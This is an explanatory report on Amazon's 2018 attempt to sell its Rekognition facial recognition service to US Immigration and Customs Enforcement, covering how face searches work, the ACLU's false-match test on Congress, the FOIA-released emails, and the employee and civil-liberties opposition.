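# Amazon's 2018 pitch of Rekognition facial recognition to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement

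## How Rekognition works and why its use by police was disputed in 2018

In June 2018, sales staff from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, met officials from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and offered them a range of cloud services, including the facial recognition product Rekognition. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a nonprofit watchdog, obtained emails about the meeting through a Freedom of Information Act request. POGO published its findings on October 23, 2018, in a Daily Beast article titled *Amazon Pushes ICE to Buy Its Face Recognition Surveillance Tech*.

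ICE belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and has two main enforcement branches. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), which received Amazon's emails, has more than 6,000 special agents and investigates cross-border crime, including child exploitation. Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO) detains and deports people. An ICE spokesperson told POGO that ERO "may have access to resources acquired by HSI."

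Any work for ICE was contentious at the time. In the spring of 2018 the Trump administration set out to prosecute every adult who crossed the Mexican border illegally, and by mid-June officials had taken more than 2,000 children from their parents as a result. ICE detained many of those parents. President Trump ordered an end to the separations on June 20, five days after an Amazon salesperson wrote to HSI to follow up on the meeting. But the argument over Rekognition had started over its use by local police, and much of it was about how often the software identifies the wrong person.

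### How a face search works

Rekognition, which Amazon released in 2016, analyzes images and video, and its functions include measuring how similar two faces are. AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, a technical description from October 2024, divides this process into four steps. The software finds the face in a picture, then crops the head and turns it upright. Next it converts the cropped picture into a "face vector," a list of numbers that represents the face. Finally, it compares that vector with another and returns a similarity score between 0 and 100. Amazon designs the score to be high for two pictures of the same person, even if the lighting, angle or expression differs, and low for pictures of different people.

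Identifying a stranger also requires a gallery, a stored set of known faces that the software compares with the new one. Amazon does not supply galleries. Customers build their own, for instance from a sheriff's archive of arrest photos, and Rekognition searches the vectors made from those photos. The product's usefulness to a buyer therefore depends a good deal on which photos the buyer has. ICE already made some use of the State Department's and the border agency's face databases.

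The customer also chooses the similarity threshold, the score above which the system reports two faces as a match. (In 2018 Amazon and its critics mostly called it the "confidence threshold.") Raising the threshold reduces false matches, in which the system matches photographs of two different people, but it also makes the system miss more people who are in the gallery. The default was 80 in 2018, and it is still 80 in AWS's *SearchFacesByImage*, the instructions for programmers on searching a gallery with one photograph.

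The similarity score, usually written as a percentage, is not the chance that a match is correct. That chance also depends on how many faces the gallery holds and whether the person is among them. AWS acknowledges in its guide *The facts on facial recognition with artificial intelligence* that even 99 percent similarity does not guarantee a match.

Police can use Rekognition in two ways. In a photo search, an investigator submits a picture of one unknown person, such as a still from a shop's security camera. Rekognition takes the largest face in the picture and returns the gallery faces that meet the threshold, best match first. The investigator can then take time to study the list.

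With live video, the software picks faces out of the stream and compares them with the gallery, so everyone who walks past the camera becomes the subject of a search. It skips some frames and returns the closest matches for the ones it analyzes, according to AWS's *Understanding the Kinesis face recognition JSON frame record*. An officer who gets an alert may have to act on it before the person leaves the street. AWS closed the live-video feature to new customers on April 30, 2026, but accounts that had used it in the previous 12 months keep their access, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*.

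### Amazon's police customers

Few people outside the business knew that Amazon was selling Rekognition to police until May 22, 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) released emails between Amazon and local agencies. The ACLU had obtained them through six months of public records requests. Its *Emails Show How Amazon Is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement* named two places where Amazon had helped set up the system. In Washington County, Oregon, the sheriff's office had built a mobile app that let deputies compare any image with a gallery of 300,000 faces. Orlando, Florida, was using Rekognition to look for people in footage from the city's surveillance cameras.

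Amazon marketed Rekognition for broader uses than either customer had adopted. It advertised that the system could identify up to 100 people in a single image and search databases of millions of faces, and it expected "tracking people" to be a common use. It also encouraged police to use Rekognition on body camera footage. Agencies in California and Arizona had expressed interest, as had several "fusion centers," where police forces and federal agencies pool intelligence. The ACLU could not establish how many governments had bought the product.

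Nicole Ozer, who directed technology and civil liberties work for the ACLU of California, wanted sales of Rekognition to stop before governments used it to "track protesters, target immigrants, and spy on entire neighborhoods." Her objection would apply even if the software never made a mistake, since more reliable identification makes people easier to track. The ACLU then showed that the software did make mistakes.

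### The test on Congress

For $12.33 in fees, the ACLU built a gallery of 25,000 publicly available arrest photos in Rekognition. It then searched that gallery with public photos of all 535 sitting members of the House and Senate, leaving the match threshold at Amazon's default of 80. The software matched 28 of them to somebody else's arrest photo. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018), published on July 26, includes the names of the three senators and 25 representatives, who came from both parties. The ACLU of Northern California, where Jacob Snow was an attorney, said it had verified the results with an independent expert.

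Nearly 40 percent of the false matches involved people of color, who made up only 20 percent of Congress. Six were members of the Congressional Black Caucus, including the civil rights leader John Lewis. The ACLU's rounded percentages imply that Rekognition falsely matched roughly 10 percent of legislators of color and 4 percent of the rest. The numbers are small (about 11 people of color and 17 others), but if race had played no part, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time.

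The cause of the disparity is less clear. Snow tied it to academic research that had found face recognition less accurate for women and for people with darker skin. The gallery could also have contributed. If people of color were overrepresented among the 25,000 arrest photos, legislators of color would have had more potential lookalikes, but Snow's account doesn't include a racial breakdown of the photos. The distinction would not matter to someone the police stopped by mistake, because police galleries are also made of arrest photos.

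Amazon objected to the 80 percent confidence threshold. In an email quoted in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), an AWS spokesperson wrote that 80 percent was fine for pictures of "hot dogs, chairs, animals," but not for identifying individuals with reasonable certainty. The spokesperson said Amazon guided customers to use 95 percent or more for law enforcement. A day later, Matt Wood, general manager of artificial intelligence at AWS, wrote in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) that police should not go below 99 percent and should treat a match as one input among others.

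He also reported that Amazon had repeated the test, searching for the members of Congress in a gallery of 850,000 faces, over 30 times the size of the ACLU's, with the threshold at 99 percent. The misidentification rate "dropped to zero," he wrote in a passage reproduced by the CCTV User Group, an association of surveillance-camera users. This is decent evidence that the threshold accounted for most of what the ACLU had found, but weaker evidence about policing. The misidentification rate doesn't count the wanted people whom a 99 percent threshold would miss, and portraits of politicians are much better pictures than most street cameras take.

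The ACLU replied that Amazon had changed its standard after the fact. In the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*, Snow pointed out that the company had gone from its default threshold of 80 percent to 95 and then to 99 within 48 hours. The ACLU could also cite a June 2017 blog post by Amazon and Washington County that showed readers how to find people in arrest photos with Rekognition. It used a threshold of 85 percent, below both of the newer figures.

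Wood maintained that Amazon's documentation already recommended 99 percent. The 2017 post does not disprove that, but it shows that Amazon had publicly demonstrated police use at a setting much closer to the ACLU's than to the one it now called the minimum.

Early in 2019, Bryan Menegus reported in Gizmodo, in *Defense of Amazon's face recognition tool undermined*, that the Washington County sheriff's office, the only police client Amazon had acknowledged, did not use the software in the way Amazon said it recommended. POGO's April 2019 analysis, *About-Face*, reported that the county had set no minimum score for a match. Its system, which Amazon had helped design, returned the five closest faces in the gallery however low they scored. A search for someone who was not in the gallery would therefore still return five incorrect candidates.

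Wood defended the arrangement on Twitter, writing that "every lead is reviewed and investigation is 100% human driven." Soon afterward, Amazon published guidelines that again told police to use a 99 percent confidence threshold whenever they used the software to identify people. POGO complained that a police department trying to follow Amazon's advice could not have known which version to follow.

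Human review is a serious defense, and probably Amazon's best one for photo searches, but it relies on people noticing when the software is wrong. That is harder when the software searches a large gallery, because it can easily find strangers who look alike. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta and Bowyer (2026) tested this problem with photo lineups like those police show to witnesses. The "suspect" in each lineup was a lookalike that software had drawn from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 images. The larger the gallery, the more often witnesses picked the wrong person, and the more confident they were in that choice.

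### False matches in a crowd

The ACLU's 28 matches out of 535 come to 5.2 percent. A hypothetical example shows what that rate would mean on live video. If a camera scanned 10,000 passers-by, five of whom were in the gallery because the police wanted them, the system might, on a generous assumption, catch all five. At 5.2 percent, the other 9,995 people would set off about 520 false alerts, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be right. At 0.1 percent, there would still be about ten false alerts, so about two alerts in three would point at the wrong person. Because wanted people are so rare in a crowd, even a small error rate among everybody else can produce more false alerts than correct ones.

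Neither rate is a fixed property of Rekognition, and the size of the gallery matters a great deal because every face in it is another chance for a false match. If each comparison carries the same small risk *p*, independently of the others, a search of *N* faces produces at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The ACLU's result implies a *p* of about 2 in a million. At that rate, 0.2 percent of searches would produce a false match with 1,000 faces in the gallery, and nearly half would with Washington County's 300,000. These figures are rough because real comparisons are not independent (some faces resemble many others), but a larger gallery clearly raises the chance of a false match. AWS likewise advises more care with larger galleries.

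A stricter threshold lowers the rate, as it did in Amazon's rerun, but also misses some of the five. Blur, shadow, an averted head or a low-resolution camera makes matching harder by changing the numbers in a face vector even though the face is the same. AWS gives the example of two people who differ only in the shape of their eyes and might look the same in identical sunglasses. Video adds more chances for error because a passer-by can appear in many analyzed frames.

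The risk of false identification also varies by demographic group. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs the largest tests of face recognition, found that rates can differ between groups by a factor of 10 or even 100, according to *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024).

The accuracy figures from 2018 are out of date because the technology has improved dramatically. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that accuracy remains much lower on surveillance images than in controlled settings such as passport checks. In *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025) compared five commercial cloud services, which NIST does not test directly, and found Rekognition among the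 more accurate. Rekognition made markedly more errors on Asian women in their set of celebrity photos but did not show the same pattern on photos of athletes, so they suspect that the choice of pictures explains much of the gap.

AWS also cites a test by iBeta, an accredited laboratory, on sharp and well-lit photographs. At a threshold of 95, Rekognition wrongly matched about 1.2 in a million pairs of different people in the demographic group where it did worst. Both tests compared faces in pairs, which understates how often a police search of a whole gallery would produce a false match. Even at 1.2 in a million, the formula above gives a false match in about 3 percent of searches against 25,000 faces.

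## What the emails between Amazon and ICE show

Jake Laperruque, a lawyer at POGO, sent ICE a FOIA request on May 30, 2018, eight days after the ACLU revealed that Amazon was selling Rekognition to police. He asked for ICE's communications with Amazon about facial recognition, along with any contracts, marketing material, training material and accuracy assessments. ICE acknowledged the request on June 25, 2018, and interpreted it as covering the previous 18 months.

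Neither of the two emails that ICE eventually released comes from those 18 months. ICE officials met Amazon on June 12, 13 days after Laperruque's request. An AWS "sales principal" wrote to HSI on June 15 to follow up. On July 31, an Amazon representative sent an ICE employee a link to the company's reply to the ACLU's test on members of Congress. ICE aims to answer FOIA requests within 20 business days, and it gave itself a ten-day extension for this one. Even the extended deadline passed before the July email was sent. ICE released three pages in mid-September, and POGO published its findings on October 23.

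Two POGO staff members, Laperruque and the former Washington Post reporter Andrea Peterson, reported and wrote the Daily Beast article. A disclosure at the end noted that Laperruque had advocated for government reforms on facial recognition. POGO had therefore requested the emails and interpreted them for the public while holding a position on the issue, but anyone could check its account against the emails online. Day (2018) was more guarded in his Seattle Times report, *Amazon officials pitched their facial recognition software to ICE*. He wrote of an "apparent" meeting and an "apparent" sales pitch, and noted that Rekognition took up one bullet point in a list of follow-up items.

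### The June email, item by item

The salesperson thanked HSI for its interest in AWS, wrote that the company was "ready and willing" to support HSI's mission, and listed "action items" from the conversation.

The list began with a one-day "Innovation Workshop focused on a big HSI problem." If HSI wanted to go further, AWS offered another meeting to explain the process and help assess HSI's "target list of 'Challenges'." The salesperson did not name the problem or any of the challenges. Knowing the problem would reveal a good deal about how HSI might have used Amazon's products.

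AWS also proposed a briefing on its artificial intelligence and machine learning technology, including Rekognition, according to MuckRock's *This week's FOIA round-up*. ITPro's *Details emerge of Amazon's facial recognition deal with US immigration service* mentions two more products from the email, predictive analytics and Elasticsearch.

Predictive analytics software uses patterns in past records to estimate what is likely to happen next. A customs investigator could use it to rank shipments by how likely they are to contain contraband, and an immigration agency could rank people in a similar way. The email referred to the tools' "core capabilities" and "deployment scenarios," or how a customer might set them up.

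Elasticsearch is a program for searching large collections of documents and other records. AWS offered it "as a managed service," meaning Amazon would run the servers and the customer would supply the data. This would be fairly ordinary office technology for an agency with a lot of case files.

Engadget's *Amazon pitched ICE on its facial recognition technology* (2018) quotes the full Rekognition entry: "Rekognition Video tagging/analysis, scalability, custom object libraries." Tagging labels objects in a video, such as cars or weapons, so that an investigator can search hours of footage for them. Scalability is the system's ability to handle more video as the amount grows. A custom object library would presumably be a set of items HSI chose for the software to recognize, such as a certain kind of package.

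None of those terms refers specifically to faces. An agency could use video tagging to find trucks in a recording without identifying anyone. The June email alone is therefore weaker evidence of a facial recognition pitch than most of the coverage implied.

The July email makes the case much stronger. Amazon's representative wrote that the company's criticisms of the ACLU test "may be of interest given your ongoing effort." Packt Hub, a technology news site, identified the linked post as Matt Wood's defense of Rekognition, which dealt with how police should use face matching. Amazon would have had little reason to send it to a customer who only wanted to label trucks. The phrase "ongoing effort" also suggests the sender thought ICE was still working on something relevant, seven weeks after the meeting.

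The emails don't establish Packt Hub's conclusion that accuracy had clearly been an issue in Amazon's discussions with ICE. They show that Amazon wanted ICE to read its side of a public dispute five days after the ACLU published its results, and Amazon may have raised the dispute without anyone at ICE asking.

### McKinsey and the "boot camps"

The June meeting took place at the Redwood City, California, office of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, whose management contract with ICE ended that summer. POGO said the firm had connected ICE with companies that sold facial recognition and other technology, a role nobody had reported before. McKinsey declined to comment.

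Amazon did not answer POGO's questions before publication. At 10:40 that night, the Daily Beast added a statement in which AWS confirmed that it had discussed Rekognition with ICE. AWS said that it and other technology companies had taken part in McKinsey-sponsored "boot camps" where several technologies, including Rekognition, were discussed. It said it had then followed up, "as we usually do," with customers who wanted to learn more, including ICE.

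This confirmed what Day had called "apparent." It also made the contact sound routine, which it may have been. Amazon's and POGO's accounts are mostly compatible, but they portray the June 12 meeting differently. POGO described ICE officials traveling to Silicon Valley to meet AWS, while Amazon described events with many companies present. Amazon gave no dates for the boot camps, so the June 12 meeting could have been one of them or a separate session. Either way, Amazon itself approached ICE in the emails that followed.

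It is also unclear whether McKinsey recommended Rekognition to ICE or only acted as host. Neither company explained whether the boot camps were part of McKinsey's paid work for ICE, or whether McKinsey had any say in which technologies the vendors presented.

### What ICE told reporters and Senator Wyden

ICE would not tell POGO how many times it had discussed Rekognition with Amazon, but called outreach to potential contractors "fairly standard." In a narrowly worded denial of a purchase, a spokesperson wrote that, according to "publicly available procurement data," ICE had no contract with Amazon for the services in question.

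Reporters paraphrased ICE's statement to POGO differently. Day reported that ICE had no contract to buy Rekognition. Bloomberg's *Amazon Pitches Facial Recognition to Monitor Immigrants* reported that ICE had no current contract with Amazon, which is a broader claim than ICE made. Even the narrower claim does not rule out a free trial or a purchase through another company, since these might not appear in procurement data under Amazon's name, but there was no evidence of either. The published passages of the emails do not mention a price or a trial.

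ICE did not rule out buying such a system later. Its spokesman, Matthew Bourke, said that HSI had used facial recognition in investigations of fraud, identity theft and child exploitation, and that it would "continue to explore cutting-edge technology" for criminal investigations.

On July 27, lawmakers led by Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote to ICE and other federal agencies to ask how they were using facial recognition and what plans they had for it. Amazon's second email reached ICE four days later. ICE replied to Wyden's office on October 16 without mentioning Amazon. It described its limited use of other agencies' face databases and a system that a contractor used in an alternatives-to-detention program, under which ICE supervises people without holding them in custody.

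ICE's reply was a poor answer to a question about the agency's intentions, because a senator relying on it would not have learned that ICE was talking to Amazon. HSI had talked to the company and was engaged in what Amazon called an "ongoing effort." The reply was accurate if a sales meeting does not count as a plan, as ICE could argue. The staff who drafted it may not have known about the emails, but the emails were not hard to find, since ICE's FOIA office had sent them to POGO four weeks earlier.

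### How far the evidence goes

The emails and Amazon's statement together show that AWS met ICE officials, discussed Rekognition with them and tried to turn the conversation into further business, none of which Amazon has disputed.

The emails also suggest that ICE was interested, but much of the evidence comes from Amazon, and salespeople have an incentive to treat a prospect as keen. Amazon thanked HSI for its interest, referred to an "ongoing effort" and described ICE as a customer who wanted to learn more. ICE's willingness to attend the meeting and its remark about exploring new technology also suggest interest, though neither shows how much it cared about Rekognition in particular, as opposed to the other products on the list.

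The emails do not show whether the workshop or the briefing happened, whether ICE tried Rekognition, or what HSI would have done with it. The ACLU filed its own FOIA request the day after POGO's article to find out more, according to *Amazon Met With ICE Officials to Market Its Facial Recognition Product* (Guliani, 2018). When ICE's FOIA office acknowledged Laperruque's request, it paraphrased the subject as "ICE's Rekognition program." The phrase could be mistaken for an admission that ICE had such a program. It does not appear in the passages of the request that ICE later quoted back to him.

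Some press coverage claimed more than this. ITPro's headline referred to a "deal," but the article described only talks. ITPro also wrote that the list of action items put Rekognition on ICE's "roadmap," but an Amazon salesperson wrote the list, so it is poor evidence of ICE's plans. Axios' *Amazon under scrutiny for marketing to ICE* described the follow-up as an apparent attempt to close a sale, but a one-day workshop and a product briefing sound more like the start of a sales process.

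The claim about Rekognition's purpose has lasted longest. Fox News' *ACLU calls out Amazon's facial recognition tool* reported that, according to the emails, Amazon had pitched Rekognition as a way to "target or identify immigrants." Privacy International's *Amazon pitches facial recognition system to US immigration authorities*, an entry in the advocacy group's collection of examples, uses the same words. Bloomberg wrote in its headline that Amazon pitched the tool "to Monitor Immigrants." The Washington Post added in the full headline of *Amazon met with ICE officials over facial recognition system* that the system "could identify immigrants," but the article also described the emails as showing talks about using Rekognition "to assist with homeland security investigations."

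The passages that POGO and the press quoted from the emails don't mention immigrants, the border or deportation. If an Amazon salesperson had proposed using Rekognition to find immigrants, POGO would surely have quoted the proposal at the top of its article.

Several outlets presented the prediction that ICE might use facial recognition on immigrants as something Amazon had written. The worry was reasonable, but Amazon had not written that.

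### Would the deportation branch have used it?

Amazon sent its June email to HSI, not to ERO, the deportation branch. The uses of facial recognition that ICE acknowledged at HSI were in criminal investigations. This is decent evidence that ICE would have used Rekognition first in criminal investigations.

It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened later, because an ICE spokesperson said that ERO might have access to resources HSI acquired, and that ICE's components could use various tools against both "cross-border crimes and illegal immigration." ICE's immigration work already included facial recognition, through the contractor's system in the alternatives-to-detention program. POGO reported that the parts of the agency often share tools and information. HSI's remit also includes crimes involving the immigration system, so its work overlaps with ERO's. Amazon's salesperson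 didn't clearly separate the two either, and thanked the recipient for an interest in supporting "ICE and the HSI mission."

Sharing a cloud service would also be fairly easy, since ERO's staff would need an account and a gallery of photos to search but no separate installation. Still, ICE said only that ERO "may" have access. None of the released records shows that anyone in ERO knew about the talks with Amazon.

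Two former ICE leaders gave POGO different predictions. Alonzo Peña, once the agency's deputy director, could imagine officials using the technology in any way they thought would increase detentions and removals. He expected the Trump administration to use it and deal with misidentifications afterward. Sarah Saldaña, who led ICE in the last years of the Obama administration, said she would be surprised if the agency adopted it before the results improved. She thought it made sense for people to test it skeptically.

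Both knew the agency well, but neither was describing a plan they had seen. POGO's most alarming scenario, in which ICE would connect cameras near hospitals and places of worship to Amazon's software, wasn't based on a plan the group had seen either. The June email mentioned video, but it is unclear from the published passages whether it would come from live cameras or from recordings investigators already had.

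### The missing records and POGO's lawsuit

ICE blacked out parts of the three pages it released, citing FOIA exemptions (b)(6) and (b)(7)(C). Both protect personal privacy, so the hidden text is probably names and contact details. The missing emails and the limited search leave larger gaps. POGO received no emails from ICE employees to Amazon, even though the two sides were evidently in contact. ICE had searched only HSI's records, and it declined without giving a reason when POGO asked it to search ERO's too.

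Laperruque appealed the refusal that POGO had reported in October. In its decision of December 11, 2018, ICE accepted that it could make new searches or change the existing ones, and sent the request back to its FOIA office.

In February 2019, Laperruque asked ICE when the new search would be finished and learned only that a program office had been given the job. In replies that March, ICE said it had queried the appropriate component but still could not give a date. In May it told him that it had closed the request with its "final response" of September 2018, and suggested he check his spam folder. He replied within the hour, on May 16, pointing out that ICE had granted his appeal and that he was still waiting for the search of ERO.

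A month later he tried again with a broader request. The original had focused on real-time tools, but Project On Government Oversight (2019) asked for records from January 2018 onward about any kind of facial recognition. It also asked which offices ICE searched and which search terms it used, which would have made it easier to tell whether the search was thorough.

POGO sued ICE on November 7, 2019, in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. (case number 1:19-cv-03372). According to Security Today's *Watchdog Group Sues ICE For Records of Facial Recognition Use*, POGO had made eight records requests in the past year, on subjects that included detention and civil rights violations, and said ICE had answered each one incompletely or not at all. ICE had told POGO it could find no more documents about facial recognition.

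POGO called it "seemingly unlikely" that no more records existed. That doubt was reasonable, because Bourke had publicly confirmed that HSI used facial recognition in criminal cases, which should have left some paperwork. It is harder to tell whether any of that paperwork concerned Amazon. It is unclear how the lawsuit ended, and no further emails between Amazon and ICE about Rekognition appear to have become public as a result.

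## Employee and ACLU opposition, and Amazon's answers, 2018 to 2020

On June 21, 2018, nine days after the meeting with ICE, a group of Amazon employees sent a protest letter to Jeff Bezos, the company's founder and chief executive. They gave no sign of knowing about the meeting, which became public only in October. They were responding to the ACLU's account of Rekognition's police customers and to news of children being taken from their parents at the border.

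### The employee letter of June 2018

The employees wanted Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement. They also wanted it to stop providing infrastructure to Palantir, a data-analysis company with a large ICE contract, and to any other partner that enabled ICE's work. Finally, they demanded openness, including a list of the law enforcement agencies that used Amazon's services and an explanation of how the agencies used them.

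In the full text, which Gizmodo published, the case against Rekognition is mostly about the police. The employees expected it to become another tool for watching people whom the authorities already targeted, such as Black activists. Their case about ICE was based on Palantir, whose software ran on AWS. ICE relied on that software to detain and deport people, so, they wrote, Amazon was already "providing infrastructure and services that enable ICE and DHS." They compared Amazon to IBM, whose machines had helped Hitler's government. The comparison was inflammatory, but it suggested that a company could share responsibility for what a customer did with general-purpose equipment.

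The demand about Palantir went further than the one about Rekognition. Gizmodo reported that it appeared to be the first time employees had asked a technology company to remove a customer from its cloud rather than cancel a particular contract. Google's staff had just persuaded the company not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. When Microsoft employees objected to their company's ICE contract that same week, chief executive Satya Nadella replied that Microsoft supplied only routine services like email and calendars.

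Nadella's distinction between specialized tools and ordinary computing would have protected most of AWS's business. Amazon could have stopped selling Rekognition to police and lost only that product's sales in one market. Accepting the Palantir demand would have required Amazon to judge its customers by whom they worked for, a much larger commitment for a company that rents out servers. But that demand was more likely to affect ICE in 2018, since ICE was using Palantir and there is no evidence that it was using Rekognition.

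More than 100 people, including some senior engineers, had signed the letter by the time Business Insider reported on it in June 2018. The total passed 450 in mid-October, according to KTVB, and organizers put it at more than 500 in July 2019. The Hill's *Amazon worker pushes Bezos to stop selling facial recognition tech* attributes over 400 signatures to June 2018, but that is probably the later total applied to the original letter. Five hundred people were about 0.1 percent of Amazon's workforce of more than half a million, but that share understates support among technical staff because much of the workforce was in warehouses.

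### Bezos's "immune response"

Bezos discussed government work on October 15 at a Wired magazine event in San Francisco. Google had recently dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, which Amazon still hoped to win. According to Vanian (2018), in *Amazon's Jeff Bezos Talks Government Contracts and Blue Origin Rockets*, Bezos said that Amazon would continue to support the Defense Department and that the country would "be in trouble" if technology companies refused to. Lee, in *Amazon's Bezos*, quoted him as saying that senior leaders had to make the right decision "even when it's unpopular."

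None of this was about ICE or the police, and the need to defend the country is a weak argument for face searches by a sheriff's office. In remarks that applied more widely, Bezos acknowledged that people might misuse new technology, but expected society to develop an "immune response" before things went too far.

An anonymous Amazon employee answered him the next day in an article on the publishing platform Medium, whose editors verified the employee's identity. "If Amazon waits, we think the harm will be difficult to undo," the employee wrote. In an accompanying interview, quoted by Fox News, the employee described the company's response to the June letter as "radio silence."

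Bezos's view is reasonable for harms that people notice and can reverse, but a person usually can't tell that the police have run a face search on them, and a deportation is hard to undo.

The employee also cited Teresa Carlson, who ran AWS's government business and had said that Amazon "unwaveringly supports" its law enforcement, defense and intelligence customers, even though it might not "know everything they're actually utilizing the tool for." On October 23, POGO published the ICE emails. Carlson's remark became more awkward for Amazon a few weeks after the employee cited it, when the company presented its terms of service as the main protection against misuse.

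### The ACLU's moratorium call and records request

The ACLU responded the next day by again calling for a moratorium on facial recognition in law enforcement and immigration enforcement until Congress and the public had debated which uses, if any, to allow. A moratorium would have restricted ICE more than a refusal by Amazon to sell Rekognition to the agency, since ICE could have bought similar software from another company.

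Neema Singh Guliani, the ACLU's senior legislative counsel, based her concern about ICE on its use of fingerprints. When local police arrest someone, the government checks the person's fingerprints against ICE's databases, and ICE can ask the police to hold the person for 48 hours. Guliani wrote that ICE made more than 142,000 of these requests in 2017. A face search needs only a photograph, so it could extend this matching to people the police had never arrested, such as people at a protest or on the way to their children's school.

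ICE would still have needed a gallery that included those people, and driver's license photos were one possible source. According to Guliani's 2019 testimony to a House committee (*Statement of Neema Singh Guliani*), Vermont had run face searches for federal agencies, and ICE and DHS had sent it several requests before the state suspended the practice in 2017.

The ACLU also filed a FOIA request with DHS, ICE and Customs and Border Protection. ACLU's *Request Under Freedom of Information Act* (2018) asked for records on facial recognition policies, purchases, meetings with vendors and all communications about Rekognition since January 2018. It also asked for records about a tweet that DHS's anti-trafficking campaign posted on July 27, the day after the ACLU published its test on Congress. The tweet said Amazon's facial recognition "could aid in fight" against trafficking, but it linked to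 a New York Times article about the test's 28 false matches.

DHS's campaign later took the tweet down. The ACLU argued that the tweet appeared to violate a federal rule against officials endorsing products, and asked for records that might reveal a conflict of interest. The tweet suggests that someone at DHS liked the product while Amazon was pitching to ICE, but it is poor evidence of what ICE wanted to buy, because a publicity campaign doesn't choose software for investigators.

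The request doesn't appear to have produced any public records. When Guliani testified seven months later, in May 2019, she still relied on ICE's October 2018 letter to Senator Wyden for information about the agency's use of facial recognition. She told the committee that ICE had not disclosed how many searches it ran or why.

The ACLU sued DHS and three of its agencies, including ICE, in March 2020, but over a different request. ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2020) sought records about airports and the border that the ACLU had requested that January. From ICE, it sought only policies on data from the border agency's biometric systems. The two batches of records that ICE released that summer, now in ACLU's *DHS Face Surveillance FOIA Database* (2020), were a response to this lawsuit and not to questions about Amazon.

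In their first joint letter to Amazon, in May 2018, civil rights groups warned that the federal government could use Rekognition to "continuously track immigrants" (Human Rights Watch, 2018). More than 85 organizations, including POGO, signed another letter on January 15, 2019. By then they could cite the ICE emails, but they referred only to discussions and to a deal that "if realized" would help the government target and separate families.

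The coalition wanted Amazon to stop supplying Rekognition to governments. In the letter, published by Human Rights Watch (2019), it contrasted Amazon with two competitors. Google had announced in December 2018 that it would not sell a facial recognition product until it had dealt with the dangers, and Microsoft's president had acknowledged the risks. The comparison with Google was fair, but Microsoft was closer to Amazon than the coalition implied, because it also continued to offer the technology to government. Microsoft did say in April 2019 that it had turned down a police agency that wanted the technology for officers' cars and body cameras.

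### Jassy's defense

Amazon gave its staff its fullest answer at a company-wide meeting on November 8, 2018. An employee asked what the company was doing about concerns over selling facial recognition to government and police organizations, "including ICE." Bezos passed the question to Andy Jassy, then the chief executive of AWS. Jassy defended Rekognition in general terms and never mentioned ICE, according to the transcript in BuzzFeed News' *Amazon Execs Addressed Concerns About Amazon Rekognition And ICE*.

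He began by saying that customers had used Rekognition to fight human trafficking, reunite missing children with their parents and prevent theft, but he gave no figures. These benefits are relevant to ICE, because HSI investigates child exploitation, but they justify only some uses. Guliani told Congress that Washington County had reportedly used Rekognition in cases as minor as the alleged shoplifting of goods worth less than $15. Amazon could have sold the software for trafficking cases and prohibited its use for petty theft or deportation.

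Jassy then compared Rekognition to computers, saying that people have also used them to do evil but nobody wants to get rid of them. He later made the same point about knives. The employees had proposed that Amazon stop selling facial recognition to certain customers, and his argument would be a good reply only if they had proposed abolishing it. Amazon could refuse those customers without condemning the technology, just as a shop can refuse to sell someone a knife without objecting to knives in general.

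Jassy said the safeguard was AWS's terms of service. Customers would lose access if they broke the terms or if Amazon found them violating people's constitutional rights. An employee told BuzzFeed News afterward that it was hard to trust a protection that was "only post-mortem," meaning it would take effect after the harm.

It was also unclear how Amazon would find out about violations. Guliani testified that the company's reply to Congress in August 2018 showed that it could not fully audit how customers used Rekognition. Amazon had a decent reason, since few customers would trust a cloud company that looked through their files, but it therefore depended on others to report violations.

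The promise about constitutional rights was also weak because Amazon would have had to decide for itself whether a customer had violated those rights. The ACLU believed that many common police uses of facial recognition already violated the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, but as of May 2019 no federal appeals court had ruled on real-time tracking or on searches of large photo databases.

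Last, Jassy said that in a democracy it is often the government's job to set the rules for technology, and that Amazon would follow them. In June 2019, he said he wished the federal government would "hurry up" and regulate facial recognition. In July, Amazon said in a statement that governments needed to clarify which uses of AI were acceptable, and that the company had proposed a framework for legislation.

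The ACLU also wanted Congress to write the rules, but it disagreed with Amazon about what should happen until then. Amazon wanted to keep selling the software while Congress deliberated, which would have left the people scanned by police to bear the risk. The ACLU wanted a moratorium, even though the software might have helped some crime victims in the meantime.

Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist for AI at Amazon, thought the company should not wait for regulation. She told the PBS program Frontline that regulation tends to lag because lawmakers understand the technology less well than the companies that build it, so those companies have to take more responsibility themselves. That argument was particularly strong for ICE, because Amazon was asking the federal government to set limits on a product while also trying to sell the government that product. Congress could have restrained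 ICE, but the administration that ran ICE had little reason to ask for restraints.

### "Never had any reported misuse"

In a September 2019 interview with Frontline, Jassy said Amazon had "never had any reported misuse" of Rekognition by law enforcement in more than two and a half years (Boghani, 2020, *Amazon Exec Defends Facial Recognition Sales to Law Enforcement*). "Let's see if somehow they abuse the technology," he said. He added that filing a complaint was easy and that a customer with a documented abuse would lose access to all of AWS, not just Rekognition.

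The absence of complaints is not reassuring, because people who have something to complain about often don't know it. Boghani described a man facing drug charges in Florida who did not learn that facial recognition had identified him until he questioned the detectives under oath. His arrest report had not mentioned it. The software wasn't Amazon's, but the same thing could happen to someone the police identified with Rekognition.

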